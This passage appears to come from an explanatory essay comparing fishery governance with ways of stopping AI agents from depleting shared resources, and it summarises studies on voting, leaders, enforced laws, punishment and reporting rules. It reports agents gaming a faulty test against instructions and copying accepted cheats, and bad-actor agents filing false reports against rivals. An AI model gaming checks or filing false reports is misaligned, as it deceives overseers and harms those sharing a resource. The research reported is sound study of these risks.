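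Much of the depletion would happen even if nobody's behaviour changed, so the experiment needs a comparison group with no capability gap. A lake where one of the five boats has double catchability has the same total fishing power as a lake where all five have 1.2 times the ordinary catchability. If everybody sticks to 40 days, the fish stocks in the two lakes follow the same path.

| Strong boat's catchability | Same fishing power spread over all five | Years until the stock falls below 50 tonnes, if all keep to 40 days |
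|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 times | never |
| 1.5 times | 1.1 times | 9.5 |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 6.9 |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 3.6 |

If a lake fished by unequally capable skippers were depleted in four years, while one fished by equally capable skippers took seven, the capability gap would have sped up depletion through the way the less capable skippers responded to it. If both lakes took seven years, the gap would have affected only how the catch was divided.

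A further version could test whether agents react as strongly to a rival's better equipment as to its cheating. One boat would have ordinary gear but go out for 80 days, which takes as many fish as 40 days with double catchability. The other four agents would see the same catches in both cases but be told different causes. The tests would also be worth repeating with a stronger model as the fifth agent, using ordinary gear, since an advantage is most likely to arise that way in practice.

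Money is unlikely to have stopped anyone. Shi and colleagues put the cost of about half a million calls to their three models at roughly $1,700.

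## Which rules have stopped AI agents from depleting a shared resource?

Most of the AI groups that emptied a lake, a pool or an orchard had no way to hold their members to a limit. Several researchers have since given agents some of the institutions that fishing communities use, such as votes, leaders, fines and expulsion. Votes and leaders have helped some groups keep a resource going for longer. Punishment has worked much less well among agents than among people. Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules in a group where one agent harvests better than the rest.

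### Voting on a limit

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents harvest from a shared stock that regrew fastest when half full, without telling them how their harvests would affect their earnings. After each harvest, an agent could pay to punish another, see how well a few others were doing, propose a rule in a sentence or two, and vote on the proposals. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

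The researchers then removed parts of this arrangement. Groups that could neither vote nor see how others were doing lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Seeing others' results without voting raised the average only to 17.6 rounds. Voting alone raised it to 27.1 rounds, and to 38.2 in groups whose agents started with selfish maxims. The selfish groups may have lasted longer because some altruistic groups took so little that a member starved. Voting helped GPT-4o much less than the other two models, with GPT-4o lasting 16.7 rounds and the others averaging 32.3.

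Gupta and colleagues tested punishment separately, on simple programs that follow fixed rules. When they switched it off in round 15, the programs used up the stock sooner. They did not run this test on language models, which could punish one another throughout, so the experiment does not show whether punishment helped them.

### Laws that the agents write

Agents can ignore a rule that is only written down. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) lets agents pass laws that the simulation carries out. Five agents share a lake like GovSim's for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units a round, saves any surplus, and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. Any agent can write a law as a short program that caps catches, fines members, moves savings between them or expels someone. A checker shows the voters what the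 law would do, and a majority can put it into force for the rest of the run.

Rehm ran each condition 40 times, five times with each of eight models. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A group that expelled a member could still count as a success.

| Sustainable catch, against a need of 35 units a round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
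| Falls to 32.5 units, 35 on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 units | 0% | 2.5% |

When fish were plentiful, laws saved a net nine of 40 runs from depletion. That gain is significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211), so it is promising but not established. Laws had almost no effect when fish were scarce.

Expelling one agent could have balanced the third lake, because the remaining four would need 28 units a round, exactly the lake's lowest yield when the group manages it well. Across the three lakes, bills to expel a named member made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of catch caps. Of the 118 such bills in the third lake, 91 went further than needed and would have expelled two or more members, often including the bill's author.

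Agents' votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented the expulsion. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when it took effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

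Letting the models reason at length and giving the group a treasury of 100 units to share out by law each raised the success rate in the third lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. Every group that succeeded by reasoning at length had expelled someone, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members. The lake's shortfall is at most seven units a round, or 84 over the game, so the treasury could have covered it for any group that also protected its fish, but almost three quarters of the groups with a treasury still failed.

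### Electing a leader

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had groups of 8 or 20 agents fish a GovSim lake for six rounds. Four of the agents, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, stood for election every round. The winner wrote a plan to guide the group, saw everyone's true catch and reported on it. Each agent still decided how much to take.

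| Group | Eight GPT-4o agents: rounds survived | Runs that lasted | Twenty GPT-4.1 agents: rounds survived | Runs that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Elected leader | 4.5 | 63% | 5.6 | 90% |
| Same group-minded leader throughout | 5.8 | 90% | 6.0 | 100% |
| Same competitive leader throughout | 1.1 | 0% | 1.5 | 10% |

Across all runs, groups with elected leaders lasted more than twice as long as leaderless ones. Groups with a permanent leader who cared about the group did better still, while those with a permanent competitive leader did about as badly as leaderless ones. Elections helped mainly by keeping out bad leaders. Voters favoured altruistic and group-minded candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes at all.

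The comparison with leaderless groups somewhat favors the elected groups. Half the members of an elected group of eight were candidates, including some altruists who took very little, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents. But in the elected groups of 20, only four members were candidates, and leaderless groups of that size emptied the lake in the first round every time. Leadership itself therefore probably accounts for much of the gain.

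### Agents rarely punish well

People will often pay to punish free riders, which can sustain cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds in which each decided how much of 20 tokens to pay into a fund, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. Before paying, each agent chose between a group whose members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away, and a group with no rewards or punishments.

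In the human experiment that this one copied, about 93% of players had joined the group with sanctions by the end. Llama 3.3 agents joined it 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. Agents based on o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, joined it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. Three of the five reasoning set-ups chose the group with sanctions less than half the time.

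Reasoning models do sometimes pay to punish others. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions, and reasoning models tended to punish more, relative to rewarding, than the other models did. But every model handed out more rewards than punishments, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The experiment dates from early 2025, and two of the reasoning set-ups were run only once.

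Punishment may not make agents cooperate more, even when they use it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish slightly lowered agents' contributions to a common fund, whereas it had raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. The agents did not appear to retaliate either, since the punishment an agent received had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next round.

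Rules that make cheating impossible have done better than rules that punish it. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 agents barter goods, and any agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. They gradually added saboteurs who always did this, until these made up nearly half the market. Honest agents gained 1,556 points each when a neutral program could carry out a trade for both sides, 1,209 when they could only talk, and 685 when they could pay to punish cheats, the worst result of the eight arrangements tested. Automatic fines from an outside regulator came third, with 1,288 points and the most equal division. Each arrangement was run only once, so the middle of the ranking could easily change.

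*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a neutral mediator worked well in four standard games played by six models. Binding contracts worked just as well in those games, but they did worse than talk alone in Ng and Shen's market, where agents rejected many contracts and broke a fifth of those that came due.

Neither study includes a resource that can run out. The closest equivalent for a shared resource is a limit the system itself enforces, such as a cap on computing that cuts off users once they have used their share. With such a limit, nobody has to notice overuse or give up anything to punish it.

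### When agents report one another

If a system cannot block overuse, someone has to report it, and reports can be false. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this in three settings, including a fishery with 4 to 20 agents. The fishery's rules came from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct for responsible fisheries, which requires sustainable catches and honest reporting. Any agent could report another, and the system could permanently remove violators. Half of the agents were bad actors. The researchers had trained some of these on bad medical advice and insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and had instructed others to win at all costs.

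In the two settings where agents competed for users' attention, the trained bad actors often reported innocent rivals. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes still has a reason to report others who do, because they take fish it could have caught. But the agents instructed to win reported everyone, and when any report led to removal, most of the group had been removed within three rounds.

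The table compares five rules in the fishery. A score of 1 means a rule removed innocent agents as readily as guilty ones, and higher scores are better.

| Rule | Bad actors trained on bad advice and code | Told to win at all costs | Also given hints to misuse reports | Told outright to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Check each report first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
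| Check, and remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Weigh reports by the reporter's record | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Under the fourth rule, a reporter's reliability is (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v is the number of its reports that proved true and f the number that proved false. A newcomer starts at 0.67, and the system investigates an agent once the reliabilities of those reporting it add up to 0.67. A reporter with ten true and ten false reports still has a reliability of 0.52, so an agent can benefit from mixing lies with true reports. Under the fifth rule, each false report counts more than the one before. If the first counts as three, the second as six and so on, the same reporter's reliability falls to 0.07.

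This last rule was the most dependable across the three settings, though not always the best. The scores measure which agents each rule removed rather than how many fish were left, and a rule could remove the right agents too late to save the stock.

### What one visible cheat does to the others

Seeing another agent break a rule can also lead agents to break it themselves. Vaid (2026) measured this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Among agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a cheat in the team's shared record that the automatic check had accepted.

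Penalising the cheat afterwards only partly reduced copying. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, 68% of agents copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw one still copied it. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

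Vaid also planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Seeing honest agents fail can also lead to cheating. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, though they had seen no one cheat. Users of a commons can likewise see that those who hold back end up with less.

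Cheating may spread more slowly among agents who share a resource, because every fisher already knows how to take more fish, whereas the agents who copied the code learned from it how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. But overfishing, unlike cheating on a test, leaves less for everyone, which gives the other agents a further reason to join in.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's programming task, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. But the same model stopped leaving apples to regrow when it shared an orchard with four less careful models. The programming task had an explicit rule and the orchard had none, so some agents may be more likely to follow a rule that others break than to keep up voluntary restraint when others don't.

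### Would fishery rules work for agents?

A limit on how many requests a user may send, or how many agents they may run, is an input control like a cap on fishing days, and it weakens in the same way. If agents double the computing they use per request every year, the same request limit allows 32 times as much computing after five years. A limit on tokens or computing time works like a catch quota. It holds however capable the agents become, and the best agent gains by doing more with the same share.

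A quota needs a unit for measuring use, which is harder to define online than in a fishery, where a tonne of cod is the same whoever lands it. The load a web page puts on servers depends on who else requests it. A quota on pages would count an obscure Wikipedia article, which the main data centre has to send afresh, the same as a popular one that a caching centre already holds. When the scarce resource is a volunteer's time, there is no consistent unit to meter, since one automated bug report may take a minute to answer and another a day.

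Once the unit is clear, use is much easier to measure on a server than at sea. A server logs every request, while a fisheries inspector has to wait in port or put a camera on board. It is harder to tell who is making the requests. Suppose a service divides 1,000 units a day equally among its accounts, and five users with one account each get 200 units. If one user opens 15 more accounts, which is easier than buying 15 more boats, each of the 20 accounts gets 50 units. That user now gets 800 units, and the other four get 50 each.

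Copying also weakens expulsion and reputation. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, a removed agent stayed out, but a real owner could restart it under another name, as the toothfish poachers replaced their ships. Under the rule with growing penalties, an agent that files one false report has to file six true ones to regain a newcomer's reliability, whereas a new account would have it immediately. Starting newcomers with no reliability would cause honest ones to be ignored too. Tying quotas and penalties to the person or company that pays for the agent is a better remedy.

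AI systems' advantages also grow faster than those of fishing boats. If boats improve by 3.2% a year, a manager who wants to keep fishing pressure within 10% of the intended level has to adjust a cap on fishing days about every three years. Requests from OpenAI's training crawler grew by 147% in the year to July 2025. If each user's requests grew at that rate, a cap on the number of users would need adjusting about every five and a half weeks. The crawler's growth reflects more crawling rather than a better crawler, but the effect on the server is the same.

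Where agents meet determines whether anyone can penalise them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, but none controls the whole. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. These correspond roughly to a lake with one owner, a regional fisheries commission and the high seas. The framework also lists standards for identifying agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

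### Where the comparison with fishing fails

Many digital resources recover immediately, so a server's owner can try a limit and change it the same day. Users also notice an overloaded server the same day, whereas the lake's skippers could overfish for 15 years while their daily catch looked healthy. Slow, hidden decline is mainly a danger for the human side of the web.

Operators can also exclude users far more easily than a coastguard can exclude ships. A company that sells computing time can close an account or refuse a request without a flag state's consent. A private computing service isn't really a commons, because its owner can keep users out. It becomes one when the owner chooses to let everyone in, as Wikipedia does, or cannot tell a disguised agent from a person.

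The third difference is that people can redesign agents, for example by clearing their memories of past cheating, which a fishing community cannot do with its members. When Vaid gave agents that had seen an accepted cheat a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem.

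But an owner can redesign an agent to take more as easily as to take less. In Rehm's tests, one sentence about duty to the community made agents in the scarce lake vote for their own expulsion 91% of the time, and one about self-interest cut this to 2.5%. An agent's restraint is therefore largely up to its owner, who gets less of the resource while the other users share the benefit.

### One allocator or self-government?

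The simplest way to prevent a race is to have one body decide who gets what. In both *Worse Together* and the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a single planner did better than separate agents. Faulkner and colleagues' results with permanent group-minded leaders also support this approach. An allocator can also decide whose job to drop when there isn't enough for everybody, which Rehm's voters seldom managed.

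How well a single allocator works depends on its motives and on what it can keep track of. Groups with a permanent competitive leader depleted the lake almost as fast as groups with no leader. Rehm also let one agent pass laws without a vote, and 15% of those groups survived the scarce lake, which was not significantly better than the 2.5% under majority rule. The sole lawmakers passed slightly fewer laws than the voters did, so authority alone did not produce a plan. A single allocator may also work less well as the group grows. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compares ways for robots to divide joint tasks, and found that a central planner did worse as robots were added, while robots that planned for themselves maintained their performance. However, the developers of the decentralised system ran that comparison, and the robots shared a goal.

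The evidence for self-government is strongest when the resource is plentiful. Voting helped Gupta and colleagues' groups survive longer, and laws probably helped Rehm's groups when there were plenty of fish. Voters' dislike of competitive candidates suggests that self-government also guards against bad rulers. It may be the only option where no single body owns the resource, as on the high seas or across many independent websites.

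The case for a single allocator is strongest when one organisation owns the resource and has no jobs of its own competing for it. A cloud provider is well placed to ration computing among its customers, unless it also trains its own models on the same machines.

When AI agents vote on how to use a resource, one user can outvote everyone else by opening extra accounts, a problem fishing villages do not have. The user who opened 15 extra accounts would have 16 of 20 votes, enough to pass any law. Agents can govern a resource by majority only after someone outside the vote has decided who counts as a member.
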